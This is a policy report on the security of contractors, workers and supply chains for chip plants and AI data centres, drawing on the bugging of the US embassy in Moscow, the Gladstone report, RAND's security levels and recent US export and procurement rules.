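# Security rules for building and supplying chip plants and AI data centres

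## How a contractor, a worker or a part can compromise a building

Construction and supply-chain security is the set of laws, contract terms and technical standards that governments use to try to keep hostile or compromised contractors, workers and components out of sensitive buildings. The strictest of these rules protect embassies, military sites and the rooms where officials read secret intelligence. Two newer kinds of building, chip plants and AI data centres, now raise the same concern. A chip plant, or fab, is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on discs of silicon called wafers. An AI data centre is a building full of networked AI chips, with its own power and cooling, where companies train AI models or run them for customers. Private companies usually own these buildings, and the rules for embassy builders do not necessarily apply to the contractors who build them.

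### Routes and harms

An adversary can compromise a building through a company, a person or a component. The company may be a contractor, supplier or maintenance firm that a foreign government owns, pressures or has infiltrated. The person may be an electrician, guard or visiting technician who has a legitimate reason to be on site but secretly works for someone else as well. The component may be anything that was altered before it arrived, such as a concrete beam or a circuit board. In practice these routes overlap, because companies send the people and the people install the parts, but each route needs its own defences. For example, a background check on an electrician cannot detect tampering in the switchgear the electrician installs.

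Spying means continually collecting what people inside say, write and do. Sabotage means damaging the building or its equipment, either at once or through something planted now for use in a crisis. Theft of designs means copying the technical information that makes the building valuable, such as the settings for manufacturing a chip or the weights of an AI model (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves). Defenders have a chance to catch a listening device because it has to keep working and send out its signal. A thief of designs may need to succeed only once. A saboteur's device can stay inactive for years, so an absence of suspicious signals is only weak evidence that a building is safe. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, describes warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already gaining access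 to American infrastructure networks for use in a future conflict.

These problems exist in any workplace but are worse in construction. A general contractor hires subcontractors, who hire others, and the eventual owner may never have heard of some of the firms on site. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), an investigation of injuries at an AI data centre in Abilene, Texas, described a "complicated web of contractors and subcontractors" in which responsibility for worker safety weakens down the chain. Responsibility for knowing who is on site presumably weakens in the same way. Crews change as each trade finishes its stage, and delivery drivers come and go all day. Later work can also hide a transmitter behind plaster or inside concrete, and the owner may have to break open walls or floors to look for it.

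### The American embassy in Moscow

The United States let the Soviet Union build the shell of the new US embassy office building in Moscow, and learned at great expense that a contractor can compromise a building.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted new embassies in the 1960s. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, they agreed to exchange sites on 16 May 1969 and signed the conditions of construction on 4 December 1972. The host country would supply the materials and do the site work, foundations and structure. The owner would supervise the other systems and finish the inside of the top four floors with its own choice of labour. The Americans therefore controlled the fittings on the sensitive floors of their Moscow embassy, but the Soviets, who were the most likely to bug the building, built the concrete structure around them.

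Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, found three reasons in the State Department's internal documents for letting Soviet workers build the American embassy in Moscow (Hyde 1990, *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*). Using American builders there would have entitled Soviet builders to work in Washington, which was also a counterintelligence problem. Soviet labour might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in the city. Hyde added a fourth reason that nobody had put in a memo. American intelligence was convinced that it could find and disarm whatever the KGB, the Soviet security service, planted.

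Work on the US embassy's new office building in Moscow began in 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares American practice there with Soviet practice at the new Soviet embassy in Washington. The Soviets accepted only concrete poured on site, while the Americans accepted precast sections that Soviet factories made elsewhere with no American watching. The Soviets inspected all materials and stopped work when they had doubts, while the Americans put the schedule first. In Washington, about 30 Soviet staff watched a daily average of 100 American workers. In Moscow, 20 to 30 Seabees (US Navy construction troops) watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, which is one watcher for every 20 to 40 workers. American blueprints labelled nearly every office by name, which showed the builders which rooms mattered. The Americans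 installed perimeter sensors and closed-circuit television, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them.

In 1980, about six months into work on the foundations, the KGB defector Victor Sheymov told the Americans that the KGB planned to fill the building with devices and that they should stop building. By Hyde's account, Sheymov described bugs inside the precast concrete and steel beams, a tunnel to the foundations through which the KGB could add more, and a final set hidden in furniture and equipment. Independent confirmation came in 1982, but construction continued for three more years. Hyde blamed the State Department's wish to avoid a diplomatic row and the intelligence agencies' faith in their own detectors.

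On 17 August 1985 the American project director ordered the Soviet contractor to stop work, with the office building about 65 per cent complete. Inspection teams then worked around the clock in silence, often in the dark and cold because the shell had no reliable power or heat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), the builders had turned lengths of steel reinforcing bar into transmitters, placed bugs where beams met, and thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors. X-rays did not reveal the devices. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary and CIA director whom the State Department asked to study the building, told reporters that the Americans found them only with a new kind of detector (Los Angeles Times, *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy*). By 1990, Hyde reported,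 engineers feared that digging out more devices would weaken the structure.

The argument over how to repair the new US embassy office building in Moscow took longer than its construction. The Senate committee recommended demolition in 1987, when the government had spent $23 million of the building's $65 million budget. Schlesinger thought replacing the top three floors would be enough. The departing Reagan administration came to favour demolition in October 1988, and the Bush administration restudied the question and reached the same conclusion in December 1989. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) sets out the estimates and objections as they stood then.

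| Proposal | Estimate in 1990 | Who favoured it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors, or the top five | $202 million, or $225 million | Schlesinger, for three floors | Bugged floors remain below |
| Demolish to the foundations and rebuild | $270 million | The White House, the State Department, the Senate's intelligence and appropriations committees | Cost, and the waste of a nearly finished shell |
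| Finish the building for unclassified use and put secure offices elsewhere | $320–350 million with a secure annex | The foreign affairs committees of both houses, in varying forms | More land, and years more negotiation |

Hyde thought all these numbers unreliable, and Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) agreed they were probably low. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) put the cost of the alternatives to demolition at $222 million to $336 million and noted that security accounted for most of the $270 million. Nobody could assemble a majority. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16–0 against the demolition plan, and the House Appropriations Committee blocked detailed engineering studies of it until August 1990.

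The solution was a compromise nicknamed "top hat". The version that the State Department took to the Senate in March 1991 would remove the top floor and add three secure ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three New Stories for U.S. Embassy in Moscow Urged* (1991). That December the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, a file of plans for the bugging and a case of the listening devices. Strauss replied that nobody would believe the set was complete. The offer changed little, which shows how hard it is to restore trust in a building.

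The Soviet Union dissolved within weeks. In June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans finish the building to an American design with American materials. Congress set aside $240 million and released it in October 1994. From January 1997 a contractor with top-secret clearance cut the eight-storey shell down to the sixth-floor slab and built four new floors and a penthouse above it. Armed guards escorted the materials from Finland. The State Department cleared the building for use on 5 May 2000, almost 15 years after the lockout.

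The State Department first estimated that the whole Moscow embassy complex, including housing, would cost $75 million to $100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). By March 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million and the department had spent about $137 million, according to GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987). The auditors blamed inflation, new requirements and a Soviet contractor short of skilled craftsmen as well as the bugs, though security changes were the most expensive contract revisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a final cost of more than $370 million. That is close to the $137 million plus the $240 million, so it probably covers the whole complex, not just the office building.

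The KGB used equipment and a guard as well as the contractor. A retired US security officer told The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the KGB had tampered with 16 typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three at the Leningrad consulate, over six years before anyone noticed in 1984. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine sergeant and guard, admitted helping the KGB get at classified material in the old embassy. A design engineer for the American contractor, a Soviet émigré, went back to the Soviet Union soon after the project ended, and investigators never settled whether the KGB had employed the engineer.

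As a result, American law now limits who may bid to build an embassy. A later intelligence directive, ICD 705, governs how contractors build rooms for the most closely held secrets.

### The African Union headquarters

A more recent case is much less clear. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, a $200 million tower that opened in 2012, and supplied its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that technicians had noticed a year earlier that data traffic peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty. The data was reportedly going to servers in Shanghai, and had been since the building opened. The African Union bought its own servers and began encrypting its communications. Mail & Guardian's *How China spied on the African Union's computers* (2018) adds that experts from Algeria and Ethiopia swept the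 building in July 2017. According to Le Monde, they removed microphones from desks and walls.

China's ambassador to the African Union, Kuang Weilin, called Le Monde's story "preposterous and absurd", as DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) reported, and Ethiopia's prime minister said there was nothing to spy on. The head of the African Union's Commission said much the same in Beijing a few days later (Africanews, 2018). Le Monde's sources were anonymous, but a former African Union official later told Reuters that the story was accurate, in an article that Carrier Management (2020) republished. The same article described a later breach, in which a group that researchers linked to China copied footage from the organisation's security cameras. That breach doesn't confirm Le Monde's story, because the servers stood in an older building across the road, and hackers can reach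 a network without having helped construct the building.

The evidence is therefore much weaker than in the Moscow case, where a Senate committee investigated and the KGB eventually handed over the plans, but I would still not dismiss it. Whichever side is right, an owner who depends on a supplier for repairs is badly placed to accuse it of wrongdoing. The former official thought a formal protest unlikely because Chinese technicians kept the organisation's systems running and had quickly repaired the network after a power failure that June.

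### What a chip plant and an AI data centre contain

Theft of designs and sabotage matter more than hidden microphones in chip plants and AI data centres, which have no diplomatic conversations to overhear. A chip plant prints circuit patterns on wafers with light, then etches, coats and cleans them through hundreds of steps. Its most valuable secrets are its customers' chip designs and its recipe, the exact settings and materials that make most of the chips work. The equipment is delicate, and a contaminated chemical or an unsteady power supply can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. An AI data centre holds valuable model weights and customers' data, and its chips are expensive and subject to export controls. Its weak points are power and cooling, without which the chips stop. Attackers have started to target such places. WilmerHale notes that in March 2026 drones hit two Amazon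 Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that in October hackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the stock. Data centres also rely on cooling controls.

Both projects are large. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, plans to invest $265 billion in 12 facilities in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Its first plant there has been producing chips in volume since late 2024, and a second is complete and due to start production in 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) estimates that the data centre in Shackelford County, near Abilene, will hold the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit of computing power), draw 1,400 megawatts and cost $53 billion.

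No company builds a chip plant or AI data centre alone. A joint venture of Austin Commercial, from Dallas, and CTCI Americas, from Houston, led work on TSMC's first Arizona plant, according to ENR's *Taiwan Semiconductor Plans to Build Second Fab at Phoenix Site*. Robb's (2025) *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* describes Lancium finding the land and supplying power for the original Abilene data centre, Crusoe putting up the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI filling them with computers. Chow names DPR Construction as a lead contractor there, and below it a local glass company and a firm whose employee was insulating pipes. A spy looking for a way in would be more likely to start with one of these subcontractors than with Oracle.

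Some of these sites take far more people to build than to run, so whoever checks the builders has to check thousands of them quickly, for jobs that many will soon leave. For TSMC's first three Arizona plants, NIST's *TSMC Arizona* gives about 6,000 manufacturing jobs and more than 20,000 construction jobs. At Abilene, *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders 2026), written for Oracle, reports up to 9,000 workers on site and nearly 20 million hours of work. Chow, also citing Oracle, gives about 8,000 workers. Those figures work out to an average of 2,200 to 2,500 hours per worker, which is less than ten months at the 60-hour weeks that one electrician there described.

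Chip plants and data centres use parts and materials from all over the world. The most advanced machines for printing circuits on wafers come from one Dutch company, ASML, and Japanese firms supply many of the wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. The Netherlands and Japan are friendly countries, but specialists still have to visit to work on the machines, and the chemicals still have to be tested. Data centres depend more directly on China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) lists generators, transformers, backup power supplies and copper cable among the equipment that relies on Chinese manufacturing, and adds that most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan. Because data centres run on these chips, a problem that goes unnoticed in a chip plant can end up in a data centre.

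### The Gladstone report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. Their April 2025 report is an alarming public account of data centre security, based on 12 months of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI company staff and executives of firms that design and build data centres. In November 2024 they joined a team of former operators and intelligence professionals on a visit to a data centre that housed AI chips for a large cloud company. The visitors asked, unusually, who had made the fire alarms and which construction company had put up the building.

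Much of what they learned is missing from the public version. Rows of asterisks replace the details of attacks and of several proposed fixes, and the rows are randomised in length so that readers cannot guess the words. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that an unredacted copy circulated in the White House.

The paper describes security as uneven, because operators follow whatever their customers' contracts require and no common standard exists. One former operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security guessed that recovery would take a year, or six months at least. Many critical parts have order backlogs lasting years, and Chinese companies make a good number of them, so China could slow repairs by delaying shipments. The paper also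 warns that foreign-made controllers and transformers could carry hidden means of sabotage. A former intelligence official interviewed for it said that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to its installation. The paper concedes that nobody will achieve this, and aims instead to make attacks hard enough to disguise that the victim could identify the attacker and retaliate.

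The main figures come from two people speaking off the cuff about one site, and outsiders cannot check an attack whose method is redacted. The claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company rests largely on interviews and publicly known hacking cases. The authors told Perrigo of two incidents, a theft of intellectual property from a big technology company's data centre and a failed attack on a component at a similar one, but named neither company. OpenAI said the criticisms of its security appeared outdated.

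The physical claim is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on secret information. Large power and cooling equipment is often exposed and takes a long time to replace. Nineteen months later, lawyers at WilmerHale advised clients who pay for such buildings to protect or relocate critical cooling, power and generator equipment that an attacker could reach.

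## Working out which rules apply to a project

The security rules for American chip plants and AI data centres come from several unrelated laws, and a developer has to check each project against all of them. Each law applies only in particular circumstances, such as when the government buys from the project or a foreign investor takes a stake in it. Two identical buildings on neighbouring plots can therefore be subject to very different rules. For example, electricians may need security clearances (government approval to see secret information) to work on one, but only the legal right to work in the US to work on the other.

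### What sets off each rule

Classified work brings the strictest rules. Before a company can perform a contract that involves classified information, the government must clear the company, which includes checking whether a foreign owner, lender or director could influence it. Staff who will see the information then need personal clearances, which normally go only to US citizens, and subcontractors who need the information must meet the same conditions. Rooms for the most closely held intelligence must also meet ICD 705. These rules apply because of access to classified information, so a roofer working on an ordinary warehouse for the same agency may need no clearance.

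Agencies also buy unclassified services, on lighter terms. A cloud company that hosts federal AI systems must meet FedRAMP, the government's common security programme for cloud services, which includes physical safeguards against insiders. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to AI data centres, 70 to 77 per cent of the organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water, are private and fall outside FedRAMP. If a project stands on federal land, the agency is the landlord and can write security terms into the lease. According to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026), the House added language to its defence spending bill in June 2026 that would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military installations.

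Subsidy conditions also apply by contract, so they bind only the chipmakers that take the money. A chipmaker that accepts a federal grant agrees to conditions that can cover foreign staff and suppliers, and it may have to repay the grant if it breaks them.

Restrictions on imported equipment apply to the product, whoever buys it. If the Federal Communications Commission has put a maker's equipment on its Covered List, new models cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The Commerce Department can prohibit particular deals in foreign communications and computing technology. WilmerHale also warns developers about an executive order on equipment for the bulk power system, which may cover a data centre's large grid equipment but excludes local distribution. These rules can rule out a supplier for any project, including a wholly private one, but they do not require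 checks on the workers who install the replacement equipment.

Advanced chips may need an export licence to leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and can attach conditions about the buyer, the building and its staff. A data centre in Texas that takes delivery of its chips there does not need one. Export rules can still apply within the country, because American law treats showing controlled technical information to a foreign worker there as an export to that worker's country. A chip plant may therefore need a licence before an engineer on a work visa can read certain process instructions.

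### Foreign investors and land near bases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review a minority stake in a business that handles critical technologies, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to WilmerHale, this applies if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in certain decisions. Under separate powers, CFIUS may review a foreign person's purchase or lease of a site near a listed military installation or inside certain ports, even if no business changes hands. The Treasury expanded this coverage in November 2024.

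CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or send it to the president, who can block or undo it. The conditions can impose personnel rules on a building that would have none without the foreign stake. Examples in the Treasury's annual reports to Congress include letting only US citizens handle certain products and telling a security officer before foreign visitors arrive.

The president has already undone a deal for a building much like a data centre. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell land on which it had installed computers to mine cryptocurrency, within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. His stated concerns included the foreign-made equipment as well as the location.

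A foreign company that builds a new plant on empty land usually isn't acquiring an American business, so CFIUS may have nothing to review except the land. TSMC built its Arizona plants this way. An investment by a foreign fund may also fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if the fund doesn't get a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions.

### Three projects compared

Consider three projects in the United States. A cloud company builds a data hall for an intelligence agency. A foreign chipmaker builds a new plant with a federal grant and sells its chips to commercial customers. An American developer builds an AI campus on private land with private money and rents it to an AI company with no government business.

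| What could set off a rule | Data hall for an intelligence agency | Subsidised chip plant | Privately financed AI campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work | Yes. Cleared company, cleared staff, approved rooms | Only if it makes chips under a classified contract | No |
| Federal purchase or federal land | Yes. The agency's contract, and its lease if on federal land | Not for ordinary commercial sales | No, until it sells to an agency or moves onto federal land |
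| Subsidy | No | Yes. The conditions of the grant | No |
| Foreign investment review | Possible, and the company's clearance also involves a check on foreign ownership | Usually only for the land, as the plant is new | Only if a foreign investor gains control or special rights, or buys or leases land near a listed site |
| Import restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export licence | Not for chips installed in the US | Possibly, before foreign staff see controlled technical data | Not for chips installed in the US |
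| Workers whom federal security rules oblige someone to vet | Those with access to secrets or to the secure site | Those whom the grant or a licence covers | In most cases, none |

Most personnel rules may not apply to a private data centre campus, even though it may hold model weights that a foreign government would want far more than the contents of many classified rooms. The American Security Project found no federal requirement for clearances or background checks on people with access to AI data centres. WilmerHale advises developers to vet anyone with privileged physical or network access.

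Some law still applies. A Justice Department programme restricts employment, vendor and investment deals that could give people linked to China and a few other countries access to large amounts of sensitive American data. Depending on its customers, the campus may therefore have to check who its technicians are. But the programme protects data, so it is unlikely to cover a pipefitter with no login. Other security requirements depend on the tenant's contract, and a tenant in a hurry for computing power may not demand much.

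The campus owner can also fall under new rules without changing the building, for example if a foreign investor asks for a board seat or a federal agency becomes a customer. Owners who assume that today's light rules will last may have to replace equipment or re-check staff later, when it costs more.

### Washington's search for a data-centre standard

President Biden's Executive Order 14141, of 14 January 2025, told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three federal sites each where private companies could build very large AI data centres, and it made security part of the competition for those sites. President Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which still offered federal land but concentrated on faster permits for big projects. Neither order set personnel rules for a campus on private land.

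Also in July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres that the military and intelligence agencies would use. Almost a year later, the American Security Project reported that nobody had produced them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July 2026. It compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already had security guidance, looks for threats that guidance misses and makes basic recommendations. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as carrying out the Action Plan's request. That is generous, because a gap analysis and basic advice fall short of a standard an inspector could apply. Comments closed on 25 September. Even a final version would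 bind a private company only if a law or a contract required it.

Congress has gone further for the Pentagon's suppliers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires, and the department must make contractors follow it through its purchasing rules. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems, and the most capable AI gets priority.

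Section 1513 applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems under an agreement with the department. Its definition of a system includes the model weights, so an AI company that sells its model to the Pentagon could have to protect the weights to a near-military standard. A landlord who only rents that company a building has no agreement with the department and does not clearly fall under the section.

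The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which is due within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The item on insider threats refers to the Defense Department's own workforce, so it is unclear how closely contractors would have to vet theirs. The secretary also has to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so contractors could argue against expensive measures such as clearances for maintenance staff.

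The defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, eight days after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own. Both versions banned certain sources of supply, which Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, counts among the year's more reasonable reforms. The final negotiations focused largely on exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach three more bills. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, one would require a way to track chips sent abroad, and one would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. None of the three covers the people who build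 or guard data centres in the United States.

Some advocates want AI added to the government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each of which has a lead agency. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth, and *The Invisible Backbone*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the president to designate AI as a whole. Designation would give the industry one agency to deal with and a channel for sharing information about threats. It probably wouldn't by itself lead to workers being vetted. Nuclear plants screen their workers because the nuclear regulator requires it, and AI data centres have no equivalent regulator. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in cyber and physical defences would take at least $2 billion of extra spending by 2030. That is under 4 per cent of the estimated cost of the one data centre in Shackelford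 County, so if the estimate is roughly right, money is not the main obstacle.

### RAND's security levels

Officials and companies also lacked a shared way to say how secure a data centre should be. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker that a company should be able to stop from stealing its model weights.

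| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

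A company at level 4 can "likely" stop most such operations, while a company at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to. I think the weaker wording at level 5 is justified, because nobody can realistically test a company's defences against a billion-dollar operation. But that also means an auditor could never really confirm level 5.

RAND designed the levels around theft of weights, so they are a poor guide to sabotage. A former operator described to Harris and Harris an attack that would cost under $20,000, which by price alone puts it between levels 2 and 3. Yet a company could reach level 4 for its weights and still have its cooling equipment exposed behind a fence.

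Several groups have since tried to turn level 5 into something a company could build. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. A task force described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* brought together more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, data centre operators and chip suppliers, to write a roadmap and a standard. Its scope is wider than theft of model weights and covers physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as hacking. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) set out a version as an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular purpose by changing and adding to it.

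Using the existing catalogue makes sense because auditors know it and Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to draw on the same NIST series. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the same approach, starting from the catalogue's set of controls for high-impact systems. It also points out that ordinary data centre standards rarely cover emanations well enough, because until recently only classified sites worried about them. Emanations are stray electrical and radio signals from which a well-equipped spy nearby might recover data.

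No government requires level 5, so companies can adopt, adapt or ignore it. A customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract, which may be the quickest way to do so for a private campus.

### Chips sent abroad

The United States briefly had detailed personnel and supplier rules for commercial AI data centres. They were part of its export controls, so they applied mainly to data centres in other countries.

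The first step was the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created in October 2024. Exporters normally needed a licence to ship advanced chips to many countries, but the programme let the bureau approve a particular data centre in advance so that suppliers could ship to it without a licence for each order. In return the bureau might want assurances from the host government, on-site reviews and "extensive physical and logical security". The list of application documents, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, included a personnel security plan and a plan to limit Chinese-origin equipment.

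The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power could go to most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave approved operators more freedom, but they had to meet a long list of security conditions.

An operator had to plan how to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. For unescorted access, it had to screen people against US sanctions lists. It was also supposed to rule out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo. Someone who had worked for a private company based in one of those countries could still qualify after extra checks on any continuing ties. Eligibility depended on employment history and connections, and the conditions did not exclude Chinese citizens as such. They were written for people entering a data centre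 and did not mention construction crews.

The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in the embargoed countries, or on anything on the Covered List. It also had to track chips in transit, inspect them on arrival and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. The ownership test came from the rules for American companies that hold classified contracts. The server areas could have no windows, and the building needed either a constant roving patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An approved outside assessor had to certify compliance with the NIST controls every year.

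These conditions were stricter than anything the United States required of a private campus at home, and they would have made a good starting point for a domestic standard. No operator had to comply with them for long enough to show what compliance would cost. In May 2025, shortly before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the bureau announced that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. A later draft rule for large exports would have required foreign buyers to accept on-site inspections by US officials, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

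The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule abolished the country tiers and the data centre programme but kept the older, general validated end-user programme.

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent them in a third country, which the old controls on shipping hardware did not clearly prevent. Under the new rule, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to or for companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Total processing performance is the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power,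 and the aggregate is the sum across all the chips.

The limit of twelve million equals only about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is roughly one five-thousandth of what the Shackelford County data centre should hold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export low-volume orders of more than twice the limit without a licence. Splitting the work between buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because the bureau adds up sites that share resources and workloads. Two linked data centres that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese group would together exceed it.

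Exporters must get information from the foreign data centre about how it screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The check extends beyond the customer who signs the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a customer in Germany, for example, can trigger the licence requirement by training models for a Chinese company on the rented chips. An operator that starts serving such a customer years after the chips arrived also needs a licence. Data centres that already provide computing power on this scale to restricted companies have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

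The rule's main exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. Separately, most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report every month. A separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only pre-approved companies.

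The bureau has moved from checking a data centre's security to checking its customers. That is probably a better way to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, since a well-guarded data centre with vetted staff can still sell to the wrong customer. It does much less against spies and saboteurs, because a data centre in Malaysia could pass every customer check in the new rule and still employ a technician who reports to a foreign intelligence service. Individual licences could bring back some of the old conditions, because the bureau reviews applications case by case, but operators would no longer have a published list to work from.

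The new rule may also be open to challenge in court. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed the bill. One of the three chip bills attached to the fiscal 2027 defence act, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. If it becomes law, it could settle some of the legal doubt.

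## Deciding who may bid

Once a public buyer knows which rules apply to its project, it can exclude some companies before looking at prices. The United States checks whether bidders for embassy projects are American companies. For classified contracts, it checks whether a foreigner could influence how the company is run. Other governments keep lists of dangerous suppliers or restrict bidders from particular countries. These rules shrink the pool of bidders, which can raise prices and delay projects.

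### The American embassy law

Congress passed the Omnibus Diplomatic Security and Antiterrorism Act in August 1986, a year after the lockout at the Moscow embassy. Its rules on building contracts, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, reserve embassy design and construction projects worth more than $25 million for American companies. They also reserve projects of any value that involve technical security, such as protection against listening devices, unless the secretary of state decides that the technology is low-level.

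To count as American for an embassy contract, a company must have its legal home and main office in the United States, and must have done similar work there or on a federal contract abroad. It must have existed there for more than five years before the government invites bids for a large contract, or more than two years for one that involves security. US citizens must hold more than half of its permanent full-time jobs in the country, and at least 65 per cent of both its principal management jobs there and the supervisory jobs on the embassy site.

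That definition doesn't cover shareholders, so an American subsidiary of a foreign group could meet it. Only the separate ownership test for classified work would apply to the parent company. The citizenship quotas for the site also don't cover workers below supervisor level, so other rules have to cover the labourers.

Foreign companies can take part openly through a joint venture if American companies own at least 51 per cent of its assets. Even a bidder that wants to rely on its parent company's money or track record must form a joint venture with it, according to the State Department inspector general's *Audit of Department of State Efforts To Promote Competition* (2022).

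The restriction applies only where there is "adequate competition", which means at least three qualified bidders with responsive bids. If fewer come forward, the department may consider foreign companies. Another exception covers countries whose laws forbid American contractors. It takes effect 30 days after the secretary of state tells four congressional committees how the department has tried to persuade the country to allow them, and what the department will do in response under the law that governs foreign embassies in the United States. In 1990 Congress also exempted the embassy in Ottawa by name.

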